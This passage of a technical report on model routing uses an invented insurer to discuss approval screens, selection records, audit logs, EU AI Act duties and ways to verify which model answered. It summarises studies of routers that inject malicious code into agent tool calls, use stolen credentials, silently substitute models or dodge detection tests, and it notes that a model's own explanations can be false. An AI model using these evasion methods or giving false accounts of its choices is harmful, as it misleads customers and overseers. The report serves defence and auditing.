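| Anything new? | No | No | Yes, the insurer has just admitted courier |
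| Who chooses | The router | Staff, once: always the strong model | Staff, for each email |

For the form, the router can choose freely among the admitted models, and staff only need to look at a monthly sample.

For the leak, the fixed rule that sends coverage questions to the strong model is enough, because an average harm of $20 is too low to justify having a person approve each choice of model. A collapsed ceiling might involve a $15,000 claim, so a claims handler should check the answer before the customer sees it. Approving the choice of model would help little, because the strong model can misread the policy even when it is the right choice.

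The medical report needs a person's review before anything is sent, because the damage from a mistake would be permanent and the insurer has little experience with one of the two email tools.

### An approver who can't see the alternatives

Suppose the assistant picks mailer for the medical report. A staff member sees the message "Allow com.example/mailer to send this email?" with the customer's address, the text and the attachment. All of these are correct, so the staff member clicks "Allow". But mailer can't send copies, so the customer gets the report and the broker gets nothing, although courier was available and could have sent it to both.

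The approver wasn't careless. The screen only let them approve or reject this email, when the choice that mattered was between mailer and courier. Rejecting it would have helped only if the approver already knew about courier. The approval may even have made things worse, because anyone who later investigates will find that a person agreed to the choice.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Some products explain the risk or show exactly what will change in a file, and others ask for approval of a whole plan. These formats help a person judge the proposed action, but to judge the choice of model or tool, the person also needs to know which alternatives the software passed over.

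For this email, the insurer's screen should show both tools and point out that courier can send copies and mailer can't. It should also state which company will receive the report, whether staff have tested the current version of each tool, and that nobody can recall the email once it's sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that permission prompts show whether people can recover from an action. Ordinary code can fill in these details from the records the insurer made when it admitted the tools. The screen should also have a third button, "Use courier", beside "Allow" and "Refuse".

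A fuller screen takes longer to read, so it suits only a small number of requests. If 200 of the insurer's requests need this approval each month, staff will see about ten per working day and can reasonably read each one, spending 20 minutes a day in total.

The insurer still has to check that they do. It can occasionally put deliberately wrong picks in the queue, with sending disabled, and count how many the approvers catch. *Habituation at the Gate* also suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. If approvers catch only one planted error in ten, the insurer shouldn't count their approval as much of a safeguard.

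Code should catch some errors before they reach an approver. Code that filters out tools with too low a recipient limit can also filter out tools with no field for copies. The approver can then concentrate on what the code can't judge, such as whether the attachment is the right report and whether the customer meant to share it with her broker.

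## Recording what was chosen and why

The insurer's approval screen can show both email tools because staff wrote down what each could do when they admitted it. Someone investigating a wrong answer months later needs similar information about a choice that nobody watched. Each choice should therefore have a log entry, called a selection record, that shows what the software chose, the candidates it chose from, the rule it applied and the evidence it used. An audit trail links these records so that an outsider can reconstruct what the system did and why.

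*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for an audit trail that links each technical decision to the people who own or approved it, and that records their reasons instead of leaving them in emails. For the claims assistant, a record that gives λ as 1 should therefore also identify the person who set it.

### Names in responses and gateway logs

The simplest record is the model's name in the response. Microsoft's router answers in the same format as a single model and names the model it chose in the "model" field. Microsoft calls this field the customer's "primary observability signal" and advises logging it. An auditor can learn from the response which model answered, but not which models the router passed over or what quality it predicted for them. InfoQ's conclusion that the router's decisions are "auditable after the fact" is therefore true only in a narrow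 sense.

Logs sometimes omit even the name of the model that was chosen. In the forum thread *LiteLLM Router in LangChain*, a developer complains that his traces in LangSmith, a logging service, show only "heavy", his own label for a group of models. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0*, operators can turn on a setting that reports the serving model in the standard field. LiteLLM first put the router's choice in a new field, but callers never saw it because common client libraries discard fields they don't recognise.

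Gateways can record more detail about each choice. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an optional addition to each response that lists the endpoints OpenRouter considered, the one it selected, the routing strategy, any failed attempts and any filter that changed the request. An attempt number of 0 means the request never reached a provider, typically because the customer's own restrictions ruled out every candidate. For the automatic router, OpenRouter also includes the task type it assigned to the prompt, such as "code:debugging".

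This record has gaps. An endpoint is one provider's copy of a model, so the list may show several companies that serve the chosen model and none of the rejected models, and it contains no scores. OpenRouter omits the metadata from cached answers and some errors, and warns that the fields may change without notice. Its documentation also gives two different names for the header that turns the metadata on. A customer who sends a name that no longer works would presumably get a normal answer and no record.

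LiteLLM's router records the reasons for individual decisions better. According to a tutorial by WiLine, each routed request is logged with its tier, its score, the chosen model and the signals that produced the score. An auditor can see, for example, that a question lost points because it contained "what is". LiteLLM's *Auto Routing* also marks whether each decision came from the scoring formula, a keyword rule or a model carried over from earlier in the session. If a language model classified the request, LiteLLM logs the cost of that call too. But the score measures how hard the request looks, not how well each model would answer it. LiteLLM plans to record the candidates, their scores and the version of the routing table.

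According to vLLM (2026), the Router Replay feature of the open-source vLLM Semantic Router stores the signals, the matched rule and the chosen model in one searchable record, which operators previously had to piece together from several log files. An older feature put some of this information in response headers. vLLM's *VSR Decision Tracking Headers* explains that the router added these headers only to successful responses that didn't come from a cache, so operators who relied on them had no record of failed requests.

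### Traces and registry histories

An agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, so its operator needs a record that connects them. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records, called traces. A trace consists of spans, each covering one timed step, such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. If the claims assistant requests "auto" and the strong model responds, the two fields show that something in between chose the model.

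Recording software can capture the model originally requested only if it sits in front of the router. agentgateway (2026) describes a gateway that holds each request while vLLM's router reads it and replaces the name in the model field with its own choice. If the router chose the strong model, a recorder placed after that step would log a request for the strong model and an answer from it, with no sign that the router had made the choice. The insurer should therefore record the requested model inside its own application.

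OpenTelemetry's default fields also leave out most of the evidence about tool choices. The list of tools the model could call, which is the candidate pool, is optional, and OpenTelemetry recommends against recording it by default because it can be large. A default trace can show that the assistant called mailer, but not that courier was available or which was listed first. Message text is optional too, so in the earlier example of the collapsed ceiling, a default trace would show that the orchestrator called the middle model, but not that its brief left out the date of the leak.

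The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still in development. Boyu Wang of the software company TrueFoundry reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. An operator who builds on them now may have to rename fields later.

The official MCP Registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so an auditor can see what a provider had published by a certain date. But the registry has never held tool definitions, and it doesn't record which application called which tool.

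| Record | Chosen component | Its version | Rejected candidates | Their scores | Router's version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's response | Yes | If the name includes it | No | No | No | No |
| OpenRouter's metadata | Yes | If the name includes it | Endpoints, perhaps not models | No | No | Strategy and task type |
| LiteLLM's routing decision | Yes | If the name includes it | Planned | Only a score for the request | Planned | Cause and signals |
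| OpenTelemetry, default fields | Yes | If the exact name is available | No | No | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry, optional fields added | Yes | If the exact name is available | Tools, but not models | No | No | Only what the model wrote |
| MCP Registry's history | No | Published versions | No | No | No | No |

### Why the last four columns matter

A choice can be judged only against its alternatives, so the record should list the other candidates as well as the model chosen. Picking the mid-tier model is sensible if the only alternative was the cheap one, but may be a mistake if the strong model was also available. The record should also list any models that a filter removed before scoring and name the filter, because a model could be missing due to a data protection rule or a typo in the configuration.

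Scores show how close each choice was. A small prediction error can reverse a near tie, so if many requests end in near ties, the insurer knows where grading more questions would help. Staff can also use the scores to check the router's predictions. About 85 percent of the requests with a predicted quality of 0.85 should get correct answers. The actual share will tend to be somewhat lower, even if the predictions are right on average, because picking the highest score favours models that the router happens to overrate.

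Routers that choose partly at random should record each candidate's chance of being picked, because staff need it to estimate later how a candidate would do on all requests of a certain kind. If the strong model had a one in four chance of getting each such request, for example, staff can count each of its results four times to make up for the requests that went to other candidates.

The router's version matters because vendors change the rule behind a name, as OpenRouter did in August 2026. Log entries from July and September may both show a request for "openrouter/auto", even though the router used different rules to choose the model. A version number would not be enough to reproduce a choice based on OpenRouter's spending ranking, because the ranking keeps changing. The router also gives priority to the model it used earlier in the same conversation, as long as that model still ranks near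 the top. An auditor would therefore also need that day's ranking and the earlier turns to repeat the choice. The version number of Microsoft's router doesn't identify its default pool, so the record has to include the pool itself.

The recorded reason should identify the mechanism that chose the model, because a fixed rule, a comparison of scores and a fallback after an error can all lead to the same choice. In its announcement of version 0.3 of its router, vLLM lists basic questions that operators must be able to answer, including which signals fired, which rule matched and which selection algorithm ran.

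### A model's own explanation

A language model that makes the choice can also explain it, as the planner in HuggingGPT did. The insurer could log "I chose mailer because it is the more reliable tool" as the reason, but the model generates this explanation like any other text, and it may not mention what determined the choice. An explanation written after the call can't have influenced it.

A stated reason can also be false. In the earlier test with identical listings, two small models usually picked whichever tool came first. An explanation that cited that tool's reliability would have been wrong, even if an auditor found it sensible.

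An auditor can learn more by changing the input and seeing whether the choice changes, as in the swap test. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a more detailed method. It asks a model which tool to call next and scores how strongly different parts of the context support a particular answer, such as "send_email". It scores the tool's arguments, such as the recipient's address, separately. An auditor might find that the customer's request supports sending an email but that the address comes from a document that should have had no influence. The scores could depend on how the question is worded, so the audit repeats the scoring with other wordings.

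Both methods need the context that the model originally had. The stated reason is still worth keeping, as a suggestion of what to test.

A router that uses a scoring formula is easier to explain, because its scores determine the choice. But you can't tell from the scores why the predictor gave the middle model 0.85, so the record should also include the source of each prediction.

### A minimum selection record

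The insurer and the following record are both invented. A customer asks in one message whether her form has arrived and whether her policy covers a leak that began before she moved in.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 48213, 5 October 2026, 09:14; text in the claim file |
| Type assigned | General enquiry, because the message contains "form" |
| Component requested | "auto" |
| Removed before scoring | None |
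| Rule | Quality − λ × cost, with λ = 1 per dollar, set by the head of claims |
| Router | Version 2.3, configuration 41 |
| Source of predictions | Averages from the September test |
| Choice and reason | Strong model, highest score |
| Attempts | 1: strong model, timed out after 30 seconds. 2: middle model, answered |
| Model that responded | Middle, August version |
| Approval | None required |

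The record also contains a line for each candidate.

| Candidate | Version | Predicted quality | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | July | 0.92 | $0.05 | 0.870 |
| Middle | August | 0.85 | $0.01 | 0.840 |
| Cheap | June | 0.70 | $0.002 | 0.698 |

If the insurer runs its own router, it can fill in every field. With a commercial router, some of the scores and predictions may be unavailable. The insurer should then enter "not disclosed" instead of leaving a blank, so that nobody mistakes a value the vendor withheld for a logging fault.

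Tool choices need a different second table, because a language model that picks a tool doesn't calculate a score for each one. The insurer should instead save the tool listings exactly as the model received them, including their order, along with each tool's version and the arguments the model passed in the call.

### Reconstructing a wrong answer

The assistant told this customer that her policy covered the leak, but the policy excludes leaks that began before it started. She complained when the insurer refused to pay.

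An investigator can first check the arithmetic. The strong model's score is 0.92 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.87, which is the highest of the three, so the router applied its rule correctly. But the strong model timed out, and the application sent the request to the model with the next highest score.

The type of request reveals a second fault. Because the customer mentioned her form, the software filed the whole message as a general enquiry, so the insurer's fixed rule that sends coverage questions to the strong model didn't apply. The router then used average quality figures, which made falling back to the middle model seem to lower the net score by only 0.03. For questions about old leaks, the router's own quality predictions are 0.88 for the strong model and 0.70 for the middle one. Their net scores are then 0.83 and 0.69, so the fallback actually lowered the score by 0.14.

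The insurer should therefore fix the software so that it checks the whole message for coverage questions and, when the strong model is unavailable, retries those questions later or passes them to a claims handler.

The record doesn't prove that the strong model would have answered correctly. Staff can estimate how likely that was by sending the saved message several times to the July version of the strong model, if its maker still offers it. LiteLLM can collect such comparisons in advance by running an alternative model alongside the real request and having a judge model grade both answers. The customer sees only the real answer. The insurer would pay for two answers and a judge on each of those requests, and might send the customer's message to a second company.

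If the insurer had logged only the name of the model that responded, the entry would be "middle", and at least four different sequences of events could have produced it.

| What happened | What a selection record would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model timed out | Strong scored highest but failed on the first attempt | Change the fallback |
| The router overrated the middle model | Middle predicted at 0.89, with a net score of 0.88 | Grade more questions and correct the predictions |
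| Someone raised λ to 5 | Net scores of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.69 | Restore the old setting |
| A filter removed the strong model | Strong listed as removed, with the filter's name | Correct the filter, or send these questions to staff |

An investigator who saw only "middle" might well blame the router and lower λ so that it favours quality. That would fix the third case and might fix the second, but it wouldn't fix the timeout, because the router had already chosen the strong model. It could also move requests that the middle model handles well to a model that costs five times as much.

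### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III also covers software that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't mention claims for property damage such as leaking ceilings, so the invented assistant is probably not high-risk, though a version that helped to price health policies would be.

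Four articles bear on records.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or puts it into service under its own name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | The provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
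| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. An insurer that builds an assistant for its own use is both provider and deployer. Six months may be too short for the insurer's own purposes, because a customer can dispute a claim much later.

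None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't say whether a high-risk system must log routing decisions. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result, but not which model was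 chosen.

Under this wording, a provider can hardly leave out the name of the responding model. Suppose a credit system divides applicants between two models, and one of them wrongly rejects more people. If the provider didn't record which model handled each applicant, it could see too many rejections but be unable to trace them to the faulty model.

The case for logging scores and the candidates the router rejected is weaker, because the provider could find the faulty model without them. It is stronger if the router itself causes the harm, for instance by sending applicants from poorer districts to the worse model, because the provider then needs to know how the router classified each applicant and which rule it applied. The article can sensibly be read as imposing a duty that grows with the router's influence on the outcome, though a regulator could read it more narrowly.

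The Act provides a firmer basis for recording changes to the candidate pool. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider that assessed three named models and the routing between them has planned for ordinary routing decisions. If a vendor then adds a fourth model to the default pool, the provider has to determine whether the change is substantial, and it needs a record that the pool changed to do so.

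Articles 19 and 26 cover logs under a company's own control, which leaves out scores that a router vendor never discloses to its customers. Before buying a router, a provider of a high-risk system therefore has to settle what the vendor will export.

People who interpret Article 12 disagree about how much a log needs to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* proposes an engineering solution built around a log of each use of the model and its details. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the leak, a log of inputs and outputs would have contained the question and the wrong answer, but not the failed attempt between them. This supports logging more, but doesn't show that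 the law requires it.

### Draft standards for logs and agent identity

Technical standards may settle some of these questions. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging numbered prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May. It has separate sections on events that point to risks, events that may indicate a substantial modification and events that help deployers monitor a system. It also requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. The VDE, a German engineering association, says that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes in its users or environment. Switching to another model would seem to be a change inside the system.

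The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it describes common requirements for logging and a model for organising the information, for use with a risk management system. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and that neither standard was finished. If the EU formally adopts the European one as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

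Records also have to identify which agent acted. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out how to record an agent's steps, but it too is still in development. An agent's name in a trace is only a label that the software wrote, so a signed agent card from the Agent2Agent protocol is better evidence of identity. An insurer that delegates work to outside agents should save the card with the record, since the operator may publish a different one later.

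### Privacy and storage

Selection records themselves take up little space. If each one is 2 kilobytes, 10,000 requests a month produce 20 megabytes of records, or 120 megabytes over six months. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte, storing them costs less than a cent a month.

Tool listings take up a lot of space if the software saves them with every call. If an agent can see 100 tools and each listing is 1 kilobyte, a round of delegation with 12,800 steps would store 1.28 gigabytes of nearly identical text. The software can instead save each distinct list once and record only a fingerprint at each step, which is a 32-byte code calculated from the list's contents. The same round then needs about half a megabyte. The fingerprint has to cover the order of the tools, because order affects which one a model picks.

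Deciding whether to record customers' messages is harder. OpenTelemetry warns that the optional message fields are likely to contain personal information, and Kong's *Gen AI OpenTelemetry spans attributes reference* gives users of its gateway a similar warning. An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required software that records prompts to let operators turn this recording off, and gave privacy as the first reason. But if the insurer had turned it off everywhere, it could not have discovered that its software had misread a question about a leak.

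The insurer already keeps customers' messages in its claim files, so the selection record can refer to the file instead of copying the text. Staff who tune the router can then study thousands of choices without reading anyone's medical history, and only an investigator needs to open the file. After the insurer deletes the file, the record still shows how the software chose, but nobody can rerun the request.

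A record can be sensitive even without the text of the message. ChatGPT's router checks conversations for signs of acute distress, and a log entry that links that category to a named customer reveals something about that person's health. The insurer should restrict access to the request-type field as it would to the message, and remove customers' names from the records it uses for routine statistics.

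When a vendor promises not to store prompts, its customer may hold the only copy of the evidence needed to review a routing decision. Microsoft says that its router analyses prompts but doesn't store them. If an insurer using the router also deletes its copy of a prompt, neither company can repeat the choice of model when one of the insurer's customers complains.

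## Checking that the record is true

The selection record lists the August version of the middle model as the one that answered the question about the old leak. The insurer's software copied that name from the response, where a gateway could have put any name, so the entry is only as reliable as whoever sent the response.

Encryption doesn't prevent this. The insurer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the provider. The answer returns the same way, so the gateway holds both the request and the answer in plain text and can change either. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that a request may pass through several routers, and that the customer usually sets up only the first.

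The log can be wrong about more than the model's name. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured ten commercial gateways and reported silent model substitutions, charges that differed from announced prices, and conversations in which the model lost information from earlier turns. A gateway might cause the last problem by dropping part of the conversation to save tokens. If that happened to the insurer, its log would contain the date of the leak even though the model never received that date.

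Asking a model for its name doesn't prove which model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, added an instruction telling three non-Llama models that they were Llama, and the models generally identified themselves that way. Even without that instruction, the models gave only their family and developer, so their answers couldn't reveal whether a smaller model from the same family had been substituted.

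### Routers that tampered with traffic

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often routers abuse their position in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They then ran an agent through each router with planted credentials that would alert the researchers if used. The split between paid and free routers comes from Crosley (2026), *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post based on the full paper.

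| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into the agent's tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine routers that injected code did so only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed them. Other routers may inject code under conditions that the researchers' tests never met.

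The study shows that tampering happens in the cheap part of the market, but its figures don't describe established gateways or companies that sign contracts with their customers. According to Crosley, the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The figure for paid routers is also very uncertain, because one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 percent.

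Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses from resellers that had public prices and accepted cards or PayPal. This is only mildly reassuring, because they sent single harmless requests and never ran the tools. Four services returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did in a second round 11 to 18 days later.

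Liu and colleagues also tested defences that a customer can set up alone. The strongest was a gate that blocks commands unless they use approved web addresses and software packages. It stopped every attack in their synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless commands. But in another test, attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time. Another defence, software that looks for unusual tool calls, flagged 89 percent of the plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones.

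The insurer's assistant sends emails, so its gate should check each recipient against the claim file before an email goes out. The gate should also reject any tool call that the request didn't permit. These checks limit the damage, but they can't show that the model wrote the call or stop a router from copying the medical report it has just forwarded.

### The LiteLLM package

The insurer could avoid outside gateways by running its own, for example with LiteLLM's open-source software. It would still risk running untrusted code, even without relying on an untrusted company. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of the LiteLLM package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, a public store for Python software. They stole passwords and access keys, including the provider keys that a gateway needs.

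*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, attributes the LiteLLM attack to stolen publishing credentials. Help Net Security attributes it to dependency confusion, in which software fetches a package of the same name from the wrong source. Mozilla.ai's account fits better with the fact that the altered versions appeared as ordinary releases of LiteLLM itself.

The public source code stayed clean, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it. An accurate selection record wouldn't have helped much either, because it would have listed version 1.82.7, which would have led an investigator to the same harmless code. The record therefore needs a fingerprint of the installed package as well as its version number.

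As with its email tools, the insurer should pin the package to one version and check its fingerprint. Mozilla.ai also recommends comparing the package with its source and installing only from a private store of vetted versions. Mozilla.ai offers a competing library, but its advice applies to any package. A fingerprint check only confirms that the package is the one somebody approved, so it doesn't help if that person approved the altered version.

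Waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided this attack, since Mozilla.ai says the altered package was live for less than an hour. But delay also leaves old flaws unfixed. Crosley describes a later LiteLLM flaw, fixed by the developers in August, that could expose provider keys. The insurer should let security fixes through quickly once a person has checked them, and make other updates wait.

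### Testing which model answered

A gateway that serves a cheap model under an expensive model's name can keep the difference in price. Cai and colleagues examined several ways to detect this from outside. The swap is easiest to detect when the substitute is a completely different model. In earlier work they cite, a program trained on writing style told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series about 80 percent of the time.

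The same method failed on compressed copies, which store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, with an accuracy of about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The copies' benchmark scores also barely differed from the originals'. A compressed copy that answers just as well does the insurer little harm, though it still makes the record false.

Token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, give a stronger signal. But many providers reveal few or none, and the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, which an insurer that uses closed models can't get.

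Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked at unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a test that matches answers to known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on a set of medical questions when accessed through Google, but about 37 percent through each of the three resellers.

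An insurer that bought access from these resellers could have tested the right model and then served its customers a much worse one. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter and other services that disclose their routes, so the failure rate they found doesn't apply to those services. They also note that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

#### Comparing patterns of answers

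Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a cheaper test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. When a model is asked to pick a number or colour at random, it gives some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ between models. The researchers asked five such questions 1,000 times each through a trusted endpoint and stored the results. To check a reseller, they asked it each question 50 times and compared how often each answer appeared with the stored results.

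In an invented example, a model says "blue" 700 times, "green" 200 times and "red" 100 times in 1,000 answers through the official service. In 50 answers through the gateway, the counts are 20, 20 and 10. A standard chi-squared test puts the chance of a difference this large at about 1 in 20,000 if both services behave alike. Miao and colleagues combine the results of all five questions into one probability, and flag the service being tested if that probability is 5 percent or less.

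With 250 requests per check, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of the four models examined most closely. Each check cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and collecting the official answers cost at most 96 cents per model.

A gateway can defeat the test by recognising the questions and sending only those to the genuine model. The test is also weaker when the gateway substitutes only a small share of requests. A similar test by Cai and colleagues did no better than chance when a compressed copy supplied 20 percent of the answers. The test can also raise false alarms, because a gateway that adds its own instructions or changes a setting may shift the pattern without changing the model. At a 5 percent threshold, an insurer that checks one honest service every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

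#### Questions with known answers

Wu and colleagues used questions that the genuine model usually answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. They chose 25 questions each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, covering recent events, obscure facts and difficult tasks. They asked each question five times through 20 resellers and through the official service, then compared the shares of correct answers.

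Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten low-priced resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and they didn't select the services at random. One low-priced service answered 41.8 percent of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 99.2 percent for the official service.

To find out what the test would miss, they mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper models. The table shows how often the test flagged the mixture.

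| Share of answers replaced | Opus 5 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5 by GPT-6 Luna | Astra by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Astra by GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% | 2.1% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 54.2% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A gateway could therefore replace a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from Luna, a cheaper related model, and almost always pass. Luna has a later knowledge cutoff than Astra, so questions about recent events don't distinguish them. These rates are also optimistic, because Wu and colleagues used the same cheap models' answers to choose the questions.

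A low score can have other causes. In an early trial, removing an instruction to refuse unknown questions coincided with a rise in Opus's correct answers from 6 to 20 out of 40. A reseller that adds such an instruction could fail the test while serving the genuine model. One service failed in the second round because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and the difference disappeared when Wu and colleagues excluded refusals.

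Results also change with time. Wu and colleagues tested 35 combinations of service and model twice, and seven gained or lost a flag between tests. One service that charged the official price showed no deficit at first but later scored 24.8 points below the official service, and some of its answers described events of the past year as still in the future. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that the next month's log entries are true.

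An insurer that lets a gateway choose the model can't decide in advance which model will get a test question. It can request each model by name, but that tests a different path from the one its customers' questions take. So it should also sort the "auto" answers by reported model and compare each group with answers from the official service.

#### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust solution. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator can't alter while it runs. The processor issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and model inside. A customer can compare the attestation with published fingerprints of the genuine model.

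The sealed area reduces output only slightly under heavy load. For a small Llama model, the loss was about 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15 percent with one request at a time.

This method can expose even a compressed copy, and a dishonest provider can't evade it by recognising test questions. But it works only if the provider runs suitable hardware and publishes the fingerprints, and the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Attestation of the model also doesn't stop an ordinary gateway from changing the answer afterwards.

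### Making the record harder to falsify

A provider could sign each response with a secret key, much as the publisher of an MCP server signs its login to the registry. If a gateway then changed the model's name or a tool call, the signature would no longer match. Liu and colleagues propose signing responses this way, but Crosley reports that they found no major provider that offers it.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a more detailed version, in which the signature links the answer to the request and trusted intermediaries record the changes they make. The developer has tested a prototype in a simulator. Even a valid signature proves only who made a statement, so a provider can still sign a false model name or an inflated token count.

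Two other proposals, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and Wang and Tian's *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), would run the gateway inside attested hardware. Wang and Tian would also have the customer specify which models may answer first and which may take over after a failure. The gateway would then sign a final record of the route, usage, prices and complete response. The insurer could have required that only the strong model answer the question about the leak, which would have prevented the gateway from falling back to the middle one. Wang and Tian's hardware prototype has completed 30 live requests, none of which involved a choice between routes.

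An append-only log protects entries after they are written. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. The log's owner could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so an outsider has to hold a recent one to detect the change. This safeguard also matters to the insurer's customers, because an insurer in a dispute has a motive to alter its own records. Liu and colleagues' version needs about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, or about 13 megabytes a month for 10,000 requests. The log doesn't correct entries that were false when written, such as the wrong model name reported by the gateway.

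| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response signed by the provider | Nobody changed the signed parts on the way | Whether the provider's statement is true | Proposal |
| Attestation of the model | Which software and model ran | Later changes to the answer | Hardware exists, but providers have to adopt it |
| Attestation of the gateway | Which gateway software handled the request | Whether the provider's statement is true | Prototype |
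| Append-only log | Nobody has rewritten old entries | Whether an entry was true at the start | Customers can use it now |
| Separate records held by customer and provider | Whether two accounts of the same traffic agree | Errors that both accounts share | Possible now with a direct provider account |

### Reconciling the logs with the bill

The last method needs no new technology, but the records have to come from different parties. Wu and colleagues showed why when they sent the same short question to GPT-6 Astra through the official service, which counted 36 input tokens, and through a reseller, which reported 4,418. The reseller may have added hidden instructions or miscounted.

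For the whole test, the reseller's reported usage came to $1.20107 at its listed prices, and it deducted $1.2011. A customer who checked the bill against the reseller's own log would have found that they matched, because both included the same unexplained tokens.

The insurer therefore needs its own estimate. Lin and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a call like this:

expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

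Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and usually sells at a discount. The reseller charged $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones, and reported 4,224 of the 4,418 as cached. At those prices, the input for that question cost 0.092 cents instead of 0.0054 cents, or 17 times as much. The ratio would be much smaller for a long document. The insurer can get a reference count by sending a few identical requests directly to the provider each month.

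The insurer can also ask for a gateway that uses the insurer's own provider account. The provider then bills the insurer directly, which gives the insurer a record that the gateway didn't write. But the gateway holds a key to that account, so the insurer should issue a separate key with a spending limit and replace that key if anything looks wrong.

Suppose the invented insurer does this and compares one month's records. Its own log groups answers by the model named in each response and counts them. The gateway's log and the provider's usage report, which supports the bill, count every attempt.

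| Model | Insurer's log | Gateway's log | Provider's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,450 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 3,040 | 3,040 |
| Cheap | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,040 | 10,040 |

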